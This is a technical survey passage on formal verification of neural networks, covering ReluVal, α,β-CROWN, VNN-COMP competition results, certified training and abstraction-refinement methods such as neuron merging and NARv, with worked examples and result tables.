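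ReluVal recovers precision by splitting the input box in two, here at x = 5. In the right half, x − y is never negative, so the ReLU is stable, the network's output is x + 4y, and its range is [23, 26]. In the left half, the ReLU remains unstable, but the ReLU's output is now at most 0.5, and the network's output range is [21, 25]. The two halves together give [21, 26], and the upper bound is exact. ReluVal repeats the split on every box where the property is still undecided. It also runs the network on a sample point in each box, usually the centre, and a violation there is a real counterexample.

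### Why splitting works for five inputs

With smaller boxes, fewer neurons are unstable, and those that remain unstable have narrower ranges. Wang and colleagues prove that, even with plain intervals, the excess width of the output range shrinks in proportion to 1/N when every input range is cut into N equal parts. But cutting d inputs into N parts each produces Nᵈ boxes. Halving every range produces 2⁵ = 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network but 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image, as with DeepGame's grid.

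Splitting one input's range also helps less when there are many inputs. If a neuron sums its inputs with equal weights and equal ranges, halving one of five input ranges narrows the neuron's range by 10%, while halving one of 784 narrows it by only 0.06%.

ReluVal bounds how strongly each input can affect the output, multiplies that bound by the width of the input's range, and cuts the input with the largest product. If the output can only rise or only fall as an input grows, ReluVal needs to check only the two ends of that input's range. The symbolic expressions help more than either of these techniques. Compared with plain intervals and splitting, they roughly halved the average depth of the tree of cuts and reduced the running time by 99.99%. Halving the depth saves so much time because each level can double the number of boxes.

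Methods that do not use boxes also slow down as the number of inputs grows. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study a simple exact method that lists every region on which the network is linear. With d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons, its running time grows roughly like n to the power h·d. Under the standard assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time, they prove that every method needs an exponent that grows at least in proportion to d in the worst case. For the ACAS Xu networks, 50³⁰ is about 10⁵¹, which is far below 10⁹⁰ but still too many regions to enumerate. The small number of inputs therefore cannot fully explain why these networks can be verified, and they must also be much easier than the worst case of their size.

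### How much faster

Wang and colleagues timed both verifiers on the ten original properties and five new ones. The table gives eight of the original ten.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: distant, slow intruder; limit on the clear-of-conflict score | 45 | over 123 h | 4.1 h | over 30× |
| 2: distant, slow intruder; clear of conflict never worst | 34 | 34 h | 33 h | 1× |
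| 3: intruder ahead and approaching; not clear of conflict | 42 | 9.7 h | 5.3 h | 2× |
| 4: slower intruder ahead, moving away; not clear of conflict | 42 | 3.9 h | 7 min | 32× |
| 6: intruder far away; clear of conflict | 1 | 61 h | 47 s | 4,729× |
| 7: large vertical separation; no strong turn | 1 | over 24 h | 2.6 h | over 9× |
| 9: intruder nearby; strong left | 1 | 32 h | 4.3 h | 7× |
| 10: intruder far away, narrower region; clear of conflict | 1 | 6.6 h | 11 s | 2,165× |

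Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal is on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, but results range from no gain on property 2 to a 24,580-fold speed-up on one of the new properties. The total running time for all fifteen properties is about 49 hours for ReluVal and at least 420 hours for Reluplex, a factor of 8.5 or more. Part of the gain may come from hardware, since ReluVal checks many boxes in parallel and constraint solvers are hard to parallelise. For property 2, Wang and colleagues left out two networks on which rounding errors had led Reluplex to report false counterexamples.

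ReluVal also found more counterexamples than the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong gradient-based method. In a test on 40 ACAS Xu properties known to be violated, ReluVal found a counterexample for each, while the attack found counterexamples for 24 when it started from 50 random points and for 6 when it started from 10.

ReluVal can also map where a property holds. Wang and colleagues used it on one network, with the encounter geometry fixed, to find the distances between 400 and 10,000 feet at which the advice is "strong right". It proved that the network gives this advice at every distance up to about 6,402 feet and found counterexamples beyond that.

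On images, ReluVal worked well only for very small perturbations. Wang and colleagues tested it on an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 neurons. It proved 956 of 1,000 test images robust when each pixel could change by 1, which must mean one of 255 grey levels, and 721 when each could change by 2. At these small radii most neurons are presumably stable, so the symbolic expressions can prove robustness with little splitting. As the radius grew to 5, the share of images proved robust fell quickly towards zero and timeouts became more frequent.

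### Symbols on top of other shapes

Xiaowei Huang, the first author of the DLV paper, was among those who took up the idea. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, built it into abstract interpretation, a general theory of over-approximating what a program can do. This kind of analysis encloses the set of possible inputs in a shape from a chosen family, then pushes the shape through the network so that it always contains every reachable value. Boxes are the quickest to compute. Zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat sides, take longer but can represent some of the relationships between neurons' values.

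Yang and colleagues add symbolic expressions to whichever family the user picks. Unlike ReluVal, they give an unstable neuron's output a new symbol s and record its range. In the second small network, the output becomes 2x + 3y − s with s in [0, 1.5], which gives the same range as before, [20, 27]. The symbol is useful in deeper networks. If one later neuron computes x + s and another computes s, their difference is exactly x, but ReluVal would treat the two as unrelated because it has replaced s with numbers.

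For fully connected ReLU networks and box-shaped regions, Yang and colleagues prove that boxes with symbols are more precise than zonotopes without them. The proof assumes their way of handling ReLUs in zonotopes. Adding symbols to zonotopes brings no further gain. On an MNIST network with 600 hidden neurons, plain boxes proved 160 neurons stable, zonotopes 200 and boxes with symbols 510. Planet, a slower constraint-based verifier, proved 558 stable. The region was narrower than a usual L∞ region, because only pixels with a brightness of at least 0.6 could change, and they could only get brighter.

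A neuron known to be stable needs no case split, so the same bounds can speed up Reluplex. Yang and colleagues repeated 25 local robustness checks from the Reluplex paper, covering five inputs at five radii on one ACAS Xu network. Computing the bounds took less than a second each time, and the total running time fell from 9.16 hours to 1.41. In one check, for the fourth input at radius 0.05, Reluplex reported a counterexample on its own but a proof with the added bounds, so at least one answer is wrong. Reluplex relies on a linear solver that rounds its numbers, which can cause such errors.

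### The same networks today

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard benchmark at VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The competition runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports a limit of 116 seconds per query.

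By then, a tool called nnenum had already settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). It passes exact or slightly enlarged sets through the network and needs no graphics processor. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxations with splitting on neurons, settled 185. Most runs now take seconds. For one proof in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), eight tools needed between 1.2 and 28 seconds.

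*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still includes ACAS Xu among its scored benchmarks, alongside image classifiers with thousands of inputs. PyRAT, which finished third overall, can split on the inputs for small networks like those in ACAS Xu, but on larger ReLU networks it splits on the neurons.

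## Linear bounds and branch and bound: the α,β-CROWN verifier

ReluVal cuts the input box into smaller boxes, which works for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but not for the thousands of pixel values in a photograph. Verifiers for image classifiers instead compute tighter bounds and split on neurons. The most successful of them, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and has won VNN-COMP every year since 2021. Its basic method, CROWN, bounds the network's output between two linear functions of the input. Later versions added adjustable numbers, α and β, to tighten those bounds.

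### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose that the input z of an unstable neuron lies between a negative number l and a positive number u for every image in the region. CROWN encloses the neuron's output between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), because any lower line would fall below part of the graph. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1. A slope of 1 is exact for positive z but too low by |l| at z = l, while a slope of 0 is exact for negative z but too low by u at z = u.

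The second small network from the previous section shows the gain over ReluVal. It has inputs x in [4, 6] and y in [4.5, 5], and its output is 2x + 3y − ReLU(x − y). Since x − y lies in [−1, 1.5], the upper line is 0.6(x − y + 1). The output is therefore at least

2x + 3y − 0.6(x − y + 1) = 1.4x + 3.6y − 0.6,

which is never below 21.2 in the box. The true minimum is 21.5, and ReluVal's bound was 20. For the maximum, the lower line with α = 1 gives x + 4y, which is at most 26, and that is exact.

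### Backwards from the margin

In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and replaces one layer at a time until only the inputs remain. For the two-input classifier from the first section, with the square of radius 0.75 around (1, 0), this takes two steps.

1. The margin is 3z₃ + z₄ − 1, where z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂). Since z₁ and z₂ are never negative, z₃ is simply z₁ + 3z₂. The neuron z₄ is unstable. It has a positive weight in the margin, so a lower bound on the margin needs its lower line, here with slope 0. The margin is then at least 3z₁ + 9z₂ − 1.
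2. Both z₁ and z₂ are unstable, with inputs between −0.5 and 2.5, and both have positive weights. With slope 1, z₁ becomes x₁ + x₂ and z₂ becomes x₁ − x₂, so the margin is at least 12x₁ − 6x₂ − 1.

A neuron with a negative weight would get its upper line. The result is the linear bound from the first section, which reaches its minimum of −2.5 at the spurious counterexample (0.25, 0.75).

The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN has to bound every neuron's input before it can bound the margin. It does this with the same kind of backward pass, starting from each hidden layer in turn.

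### Optimising the slopes: α

Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can search for the choice that gives the highest one. If z₁ has slope α₁ and z₂ has slope α₂, the margin is at least

3α₁(x₁ + x₂) + 9α₂(x₁ − x₂) − 1.

With both slopes at 0, the minimum over the square is −1, and with both at 1 it is −2.5. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ between 1/3 and 1, it is 2 − 4.5α₂. Following the gradient therefore lowers α₂ until it reaches 1/3. There the two x₂ terms cancel and the bound becomes 6x₁ − 1, which is at least 0.5. This proves the classifier robust at radius 0.75 without the two cases that the first section needed. No higher bound is possible, since the margin at (0.25, 0.25) is exactly 0.5.

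α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all unstable neurons together, with the same kind of gradient method used to train networks. It can stop at any time and still give a sound bound.

### Splitting on neurons

The upper line has no adjustable slope, so α cannot remove its error. Suppose the second small network's output must stay above 21.4. The bound of 21.2 does not prove this, and no choice of slopes can raise it enough. Branch and bound then splits the problem on the sign of x − y. Where x < y, the ReLU outputs 0 and the network's output is 2x + 3y, which is at least 21.5. Where x ≥ y, the network's output is x + 4y, which is at least 22. Both bounds exceed 21.4, so the property holds.

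In a large network, each half still contains other unstable neurons and may need further splits, producing a tree of subproblems. A split removes one neuron's error and often tightens the bounds of later neurons too. For networks with few inputs, α,β-CROWN can still divide the input box. The simplest rule in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is to cut the box's longest edge.

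The order in which a verifier visits the subproblems matters mainly when the property is false, because proving a true property means closing every branch whatever the order. Zhang and colleagues first visit the subproblems that look most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by how negative the bound is and how many splits have already been made. They report speed-ups of up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10, with the largest gains on false properties.

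### Using the split in the bound: β

After a split, a linear bound may reach its minimum over the input region at a point outside the half being checked, a complication that the last example avoided. If we keep all first-layer slopes at 1 in the two-input classifier and split on z₂, then in the half where z₂ is inactive, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0 and the margin is at least 3(x₁ + x₂) − 1. The minimum of this expression over the square is −2.5, at (0.25, −0.75), but that corner is outside this half because x₁ − x₂ equals 1 there.

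One remedy is to give each subproblem to a linear programming solver, which respects the extra condition but is slow. β-CROWN puts the condition into the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In this half x₂ − x₁ is never negative, so subtracting β(x₂ − x₁) can only lower the expression:

3(x₁ + x₂) − 1 ≥ 3(x₁ + x₂) − 1 − β(x₂ − x₁).

The right-hand side is a valid bound for the half, and its minimum over the whole square is easy to compute. With β = 3, the bound becomes 6x₁ − 1, which is at least 0.5. In the other half, where x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, setting β = 6 turns 12x₁ − 6x₂ − 1 into 6x₁ − 1 as well.

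For a neuron deeper in the network, the backward pass adds the term when it reaches that neuron's layer, then propagates it to the inputs with the rest of the bound. Each split has its own multiplier, and the program optimises all the multipliers together with the slopes.

### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that every real counterexample must satisfy but some spurious ones violate. α,β-CROWN can derive such inequalities from branches that it has already closed. Suppose it has proved a subproblem in which neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 inactive and neuron 3 active, and the proof did not need the condition on neuron 3. Then no counterexample anywhere has neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive. If s₁ and s₂ are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, this means

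s₁ − s₂ ≤ 0,

and the inequality also holds in the branch where neuron 3 is inactive. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, cuts of this kind tighten the bound at the root of the tree and reduce the depth of the search.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) added a way to shrink subproblems before bounding them again. With both first-layer slopes at 1, the classifier's margin was at least 12x₁ − 6x₂ − 1. The property holds wherever this bound is positive, so any counterexample must satisfy 12x₁ − 6x₂ ≤ 1. Since x₂ is at most 0.75, x₁ must be below 0.46, and since x₁ is at least 0.25, x₂ must be at least 0.33. The remaining box covers 4% of the square. Inside it, x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so z₁ is stable, and a second pass with slope 0 for z₂ gives a margin of at least 0.75, which completes the proof without a split.

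The method also uses linear constraints to tighten the bounds of neurons inside the network, and works whether the verifier splits on inputs or on neurons. The developers estimate that clipping more than halved problem size and running time on one set of control problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

### What became of exhaustive search

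Like DLV, branch and bound searches exhaustively, but over activation patterns instead of grid points. An activation pattern specifies whether each unstable neuron is active or inactive. The network is exactly linear within each pattern, so the search cannot miss a change of class between points, as DLV's could. The verifier examines very few patterns individually. For example, if 1,000 neurons are unstable and the bound turns positive after ten splits, that one bound covers 2⁹⁹⁰ patterns.

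In the worst case no branch closes early, and k unstable neurons still lead to 2ᵏ subproblems. The number of unstable neurons also depends on how the network is written. The VNN-COMP benchmark Relusplitter rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the benchmark's instances in 2025 and all 120 instances of a smaller set in 2026.

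Another benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled all 100 formulas, half of which are unsatisfiable, with a limit of about 100 seconds each. So problems from a hard family can still be manageable at moderate size.

### Thousands of subproblems at once

A backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do fast. All subproblems of one query share the network's weights and differ only in their bounds, slopes, splits and multipliers, so the verifier can stack thousands of them and bound them all in one pass. Linear programming solvers typically run on ordinary processors and cannot match this speed, which is the practical reason for using β.

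*Scaling Neural Network Verification* describes a run in which α,β-CROWN processed 49,888 subproblems in ten rounds on a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons. The network's weights take up 1.5 MB, but the slopes took up about 1.5 GB because every subproblem in the batch needs its own set.

The paper also splits a single verification across two GPUs, with mixed success. In one scheme, each GPU stores and computes with half of every weight matrix, which cuts peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 GB on a network with one very wide hidden layer. In deeper networks this scheme falls back on interval arithmetic for some neurons, and on a six-layer digit classifier the bounds moved by up to 792, which makes them useless. In a second scheme, each GPU stores half of each matrix, but the GPUs reassemble it before use. The bounds stay identical, and wide networks need 34% to 39% less peak memory.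 That saving disappears in branch and bound, where the slopes take up most of the memory. On the digit classifier each GPU needed 1,541 MB, against 1,537 MB for a single GPU. Both GPUs work on the same subproblems, so the search gets no faster. The paper leaves dividing the subproblems between them to future work.

### Which neuron to split

The choice of first split can halve or double the size of the search tree. The standard rule in α,β-CROWN, filtered smart branching, ranks the unstable neurons with a quickly computed score, tests a split on each of the top candidates and keeps the one that improves the bounds most. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also simulate a second split in each half, for 15 candidates. They do this only in the first five rounds, when a choice affects the most subproblems.

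Their score favors splits that improve both halves. If a split improves one half by a and the other by b, its score is ab/(a + b + 1). Improvements of 5 and 5 score 2.3, while 9 and 1 score 0.8.

On 1,072 robustness queries for image classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 619 with lookahead and 617 without. Lookahead made proofs that needed branching 15% to 24% faster on average, depending on the network. The paper's abstract reports up to 57% more solved instances, but that figure comes from Marabou, a verifier that runs on CPUs, which solved 47 of 235 instances on one benchmark with lookahead and 30 without. *Counterexample Guided Branching* instead branches on the neuron whose relaxation error contributes most to the current spurious counterexample.

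### How the competition works

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance has a network, a specification and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits should total at most six hours. The organisers run all tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Teams can choose between machines with a GPU and one with 64 processor cores, and most choose a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

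A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout or "unknown". On each benchmark, the best tool scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

The penalty catches false counterexamples more reliably than false proofs. A tool that reports a violation must supply the counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. Nobody checks proofs directly, so a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample to the same property. In 2025 the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, while α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29. The two tools therefore contradicted each other on at least 19 instances, yet NNV won the benchmark under the strictest reading of the rules. When Kaulen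 and colleagues allowed for small rounding differences, NNV lost points on exactly 19 instances.

Seven tools took part in the final evaluation in 2025. α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. In 2026 there were thirteen tools and 24 benchmarks in the main track. Ladner and colleagues ranked α,β-CROWN first again, with 2,344.0 out of 2,400. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances and gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

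Vibecheck came second, with 2,278.6 points and no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines most of the known techniques, including zonotopes, α-style slope optimisation and branch and bound on a GPU. According to both competition reports, the leading tools have converged on this approach.

### Results on image classifiers

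The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on image benchmarks. "Open" means that it did not settle the instance correctly within the time limit.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | 2025: proved / refuted / open | 2026: proved / refuted / open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 / 29 / 71 | 127 / 33 / 40 |
| TinyImageNet, one residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 / 38 / 25 | 139 / 38 / 23 |
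| ImageNet, VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 17 / 1 / 0 | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10, two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 / 0 / 75 | 123 / 0 / 77 |
| Traffic signs, three binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 / 43 / 2 | 0 / 36 / 9 |

The instances change from year to year, so small differences mean little. The success rates on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers also understate what the verifier can do on an average image, because the proposers removed the cases that plain CROWN can prove and the time limit is only 100 seconds.

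SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in 2026, shows how much branching contributes. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, but does no branching. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN also found 127 proofs, while SuperSimple found none.

The number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. VGG16, the architecture on which DLV once reported safety without a proof, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN settles every VGG16 instance and leaves more than a third of the transformer instances open. The VGG16 specifications allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, and the narrow ones leave most of the network stable. The transformer specifications allow every pixel value to change by 1/255, a single grey level. The transformers also contain operations that are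 harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU, even though the proposers reduced the number of layers and replaced one difficult component.

In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This would be a large advance, but there is reason to doubt the result. ACT settled only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The transformer benchmark's proposers also warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers, because they removed nearly all instances with counterexamples.

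Some regions are also tiny in physical terms. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier of indoor objects gives the same output when the camera moves. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 instances, for movements such as shifting 0.01 mm forwards or rotating by 0.00025 degrees.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Many of these classifiers were trained in ways that make them easier to verify. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the network's error over the whole region around each training image, whereas ordinary training lowers only the error on the image. It usually computes this bound with interval arithmetic, which takes little computation. Simple bounds are fairly tight on the resulting networks. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN bounds. Both transformers were trained on adversarial examples, and the training of one also included a small interval term.

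Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP 2026 that measures what this training achieves. The training objective for its six convolutional networks mixes the error on an adversarial example with the interval bound. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness.

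| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

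Training for these guarantees greatly reduces accuracy. Networks trained only for accuracy exceed 95% on CIFAR-10, while those trained to withstand changes of eight grey levels classify 57% of images correctly and are provably robust on about 35%. The verifier times out least often on these robust networks, presumably because training for a larger ε favours tight bounds more strongly.

Most of the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy comes from the networks' lack of robustness. For the standard-width network at 2/255, the gap is 17.5 percentage points, and timeouts can explain at most 6.6 of them. The other 11 or so points are test images that the network classifies correctly but that have a real counterexample nearby.

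The wide network's certified accuracy at the same ε is almost six points lower, but if every image that timed out were in fact robust, it would reach 74.6%, against 72.6% for the narrower network. The wide network may well be the more robust of the two, but α,β-CROWN cannot settle this within 1,000 seconds per image. For the competition, Kaulen drew 60 instances from the six networks, deliberately including many slow ones and timeouts. With an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN proved 27, refuted 11 and left 22 undecided.

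## Abstraction-refinement: proving a property on a simplified network

Abstraction-refinement simplifies the network rather than splitting the problem into parts, as branch and bound does. Whenever the simplification causes a false alarm, the method undoes some of it. The general technique was already well established when Huang and colleagues asked in 2017 whether it could make neural network verification scale. Edmund Clarke and colleagues had published its counterexample-guided form in 2000 for model checking, a standard way of verifying hardware and software.

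### The loop

The method is easiest to describe for a network with a single output that must never exceed a limit c. A classifier fits this form if the output is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class, which must stay below 0. The verifier works in four steps:

1. Build a simplified model whose output is at least as high as the network's for every input in the region.
2. Try to prove that the model's output never exceeds c. If this works, the property holds for the network too.
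3. If it fails, take the input at which the model exceeds c and run the real network on it. If the network also exceeds c, the input is a real counterexample.
4. If the network stays within the limit, the counterexample is spurious. Make the model more exact and go back to step 2.

The loop is complete if the program checking the model is complete and repeated refinement eventually restores the original network. A coarser model is quicker to check but causes more false alarms, each of which requires another round of refinement.

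### Boxes around a sigmoid

The earliest attempt, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), simplified the activation function. In it, Pulina and Tacchella verified a network that predicts the position of an industrial robot's hand along one axis from the angles of its six joints. The network has six inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, so the "six neurons" that Huang and colleagues mention are probably the inputs.

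The hidden neurons use the logistic sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A solver for linear constraints cannot handle this curve exactly, so Pulina and Tacchella cut the z-axis into pieces of length p and draw a box around the curve over each piece. The curve is steepest at z = 0, where its slope is 1/4, so it never rises by more than p/4 over one piece. With p = 0.5, a box 0.125 high is enough for every piece.

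A solver then looks for inputs at which the boxes allow an output outside the permitted range. If it finds a small box of such inputs, the tool runs the real network on the midpoint of that box. If the real output is within the permitted range, the tool divides p by 1.1 and starts again.

All the training examples had positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, but the network's outputs do not always stay within those limits. The tool found real counterexamples for every range it tried up to ±0.55 metres and proved ±0.575 after 11 rounds, in about six seconds. By then p had fallen only to about 0.19. Starting with a fine model would have been much slower. For the easy range of ±0.65, the solver takes 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and 27 hours with p = 0.005.

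This refinement is crude, because it shrinks every box by the same factor no matter where the false alarm arose. Pulina and Tacchella call it "counterexample triggered" rather than counterexample-guided. They also used the spurious counterexamples as training data. Adding one, with the correct position from a simulator, reduced the provable range from ±0.575 to ±0.4, and adding a second reduced it to ±0.355. Ten networks, each retrained with one random extra example, got no lower than ±0.47. In some cases, however, the tool could no longer prove a range after retraining that it had proved before.

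*Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), a post on the blog decomposition.al, doubts that a range property is very interesting, since a programmer could simply clip the output to the range. It also questions whether the method applies to classifiers. Clipping does not help a classifier, because the property concerns which score is highest. The method does apply, because local robustness only requires the margin, a single number, to stay positive.

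Later work on sigmoid networks made the refinement more selective. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) describes a counterexample-guided version for S-shaped activation functions and tests it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This version uses sloping line segments instead of boxes.

### Merging neurons

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, reduce the number of neurons without changing the activation function. Their basic step merges two neurons of the same layer in a way that never decreases the network's output.

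Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

The merged neuron gets the larger of the two incoming weights from each input, which is 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Its outgoing weight is the sum of the old ones, 1 + 1 = 2. The merged network therefore outputs

2·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

Since neither input can be negative, 2x₁ − x₂ is at least as large as both x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁ − 3x₂, so the merged output is never below y.

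The highest output of the merged network is 4, at (1, 0). This proves y ≤ 5 for the original network. For the stricter property y ≤ 3.5, the merged network gives (1, 0) as a counterexample. The original network outputs 1 + 2 = 3 there, so the counterexample is spurious. Splitting the merged neuron restores the original network, whose highest output is 3, so y ≤ 3.5 holds.

In a network with more neurons, the program must choose which to split off. Elboher and colleagues give an example in which three neurons with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3) are merged into one with weights (4, −1). At the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the original neurons output 1, 4 and 2, while the merged neuron outputs 4. For each original neuron, the program multiplies the change in each incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value and keeps the largest product. The results are 9, 0 and 4, so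 it splits off the first neuron and leaves the other two merged.

In deeper networks, raising one neuron's value can raise the output along one path and lower it along another. Elboher and colleagues therefore first replace each hidden neuron with up to four copies. The copies have the same incoming weights and the same value, but the outgoing weights are divided among them. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and increasing its value always pushes the final output in the same direction. Two neurons may merge only if they match in both sign and direction. To push the output up, the merged neuron gets the larger incoming weights if increasing its value raises the output, and the smaller ones if increasing its value lowers the output.

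Merging as far as these rules allow leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer. But before merging, the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network become as many as 1,200, so the network ends up smaller than the original only if merging removes more neurons than were added.

Elboher and colleagues used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to check the merged networks and compared this approach with Marabou alone. Each query had a 20-hour limit.

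- On 90 queries about two ACAS Xu properties, Marabou solved 58 with merging and 35 without. On the queries that both versions solved, the median time was 1,045 seconds with merging and 63,671 without.
- On 900 local robustness queries, Marabou solved 805 with merging and 893 without. The median on those that both solved was 0.026 seconds with merging and 15 seconds without.

Merging made the typical robustness query much faster but left 88 more queries unsolved. This is probably because many robust inputs have a large margin, so even a very coarse network is enough to prove them robust, while inputs with a small margin need many rounds of refinement.

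On the robustness queries, the final network used to decide the property had 104 neurons on average, a third of the original 310. On the other 90 queries, it averaged 385 neurons, more than the original, but was still much faster to verify. Elboher and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the original neurons were still merged. Merging everything at once was almost always faster than merging only until the property failed on some sample inputs, although they had expected the more cautious start to work best.

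### Freezing neurons

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, improved this method in a tool called NARv. It needs only two copies of each neuron, because it sorts the copies only by whether increasing their value raises or lowers the final output. NARv can also simplify the network by replacing a neuron with a constant. The constant is the neuron's upper bound over the region if increasing the neuron raises the output, and its lower bound otherwise. The constant then becomes part of the next layer's biases, and the neuron is removed.

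In the worked example, x₁ − x₂ is never more than 1. Freezing the first neuron at 1 gives

y ≤ 1 + ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) ≤ 3,

which proves y ≤ 3.5 with a single remaining neuron and no refinement. Merging failed here because the two neurons have quite different weights. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the true output at one input is 5, merging raises it to 15 and freezing raises it to 7. NARv estimates the loss from each possible step and takes the smaller one. The upper and lower bounds come from ReluVal's symbolic intervals.

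Refinement also has to account for the order in which NARv simplified the network. Suppose one neuron sends weights 1 and 0 to two neurons in the next layer, and another sends 0 and 1. Merging the later pair first keeps the larger weight from each earlier neuron, giving 1 and 1, and merging the earlier pair then adds these to give 2. Merging the earlier pair first adds the weights into each later neuron, giving 1 and 1, and merging the later pair then keeps the larger, which is 1. The two orders give different networks, so undoing steps in the wrong order can produce a network that no longer over-approximates the original. NARv records which steps depend on which, and undoes a step only if no remaining step depends on it.

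Liu and colleagues tested NARv with Marabou and with Planet, another complete solver. The MNIST network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and the CIFAR-10 network has six hidden layers of 100 neurons each. There are 25 MNIST problems and 12 CIFAR-10 problems for each radius. The table shows how many problems each combination solved within ten hours and the average time, counting each timeout as 36,000 seconds.

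| Network and L∞ radius | Marabou alone | Marabou with NARv | Planet alone | Planet with NARv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | 25 (60 s) | 25 (100 s) | 25 (366 s) | 25 (119 s) |
| MNIST, 0.03 | 22 (7,085 s) | 25 (972 s) | 25 (1,182 s) | 25 (260 s) |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 7 (28,465 s) | 20 (8,057 s) | 25 (1,276 s) | 25 (586 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 12 (8,824 s) | 12 (1,582 s) | 1 (34,642 s) | 8 (12,682 s) |
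| CIFAR-10, 0.004 | 0 (36,000 s) | 7 (15,201 s) | 0 (36,000 s) | 3 (21,187 s) |

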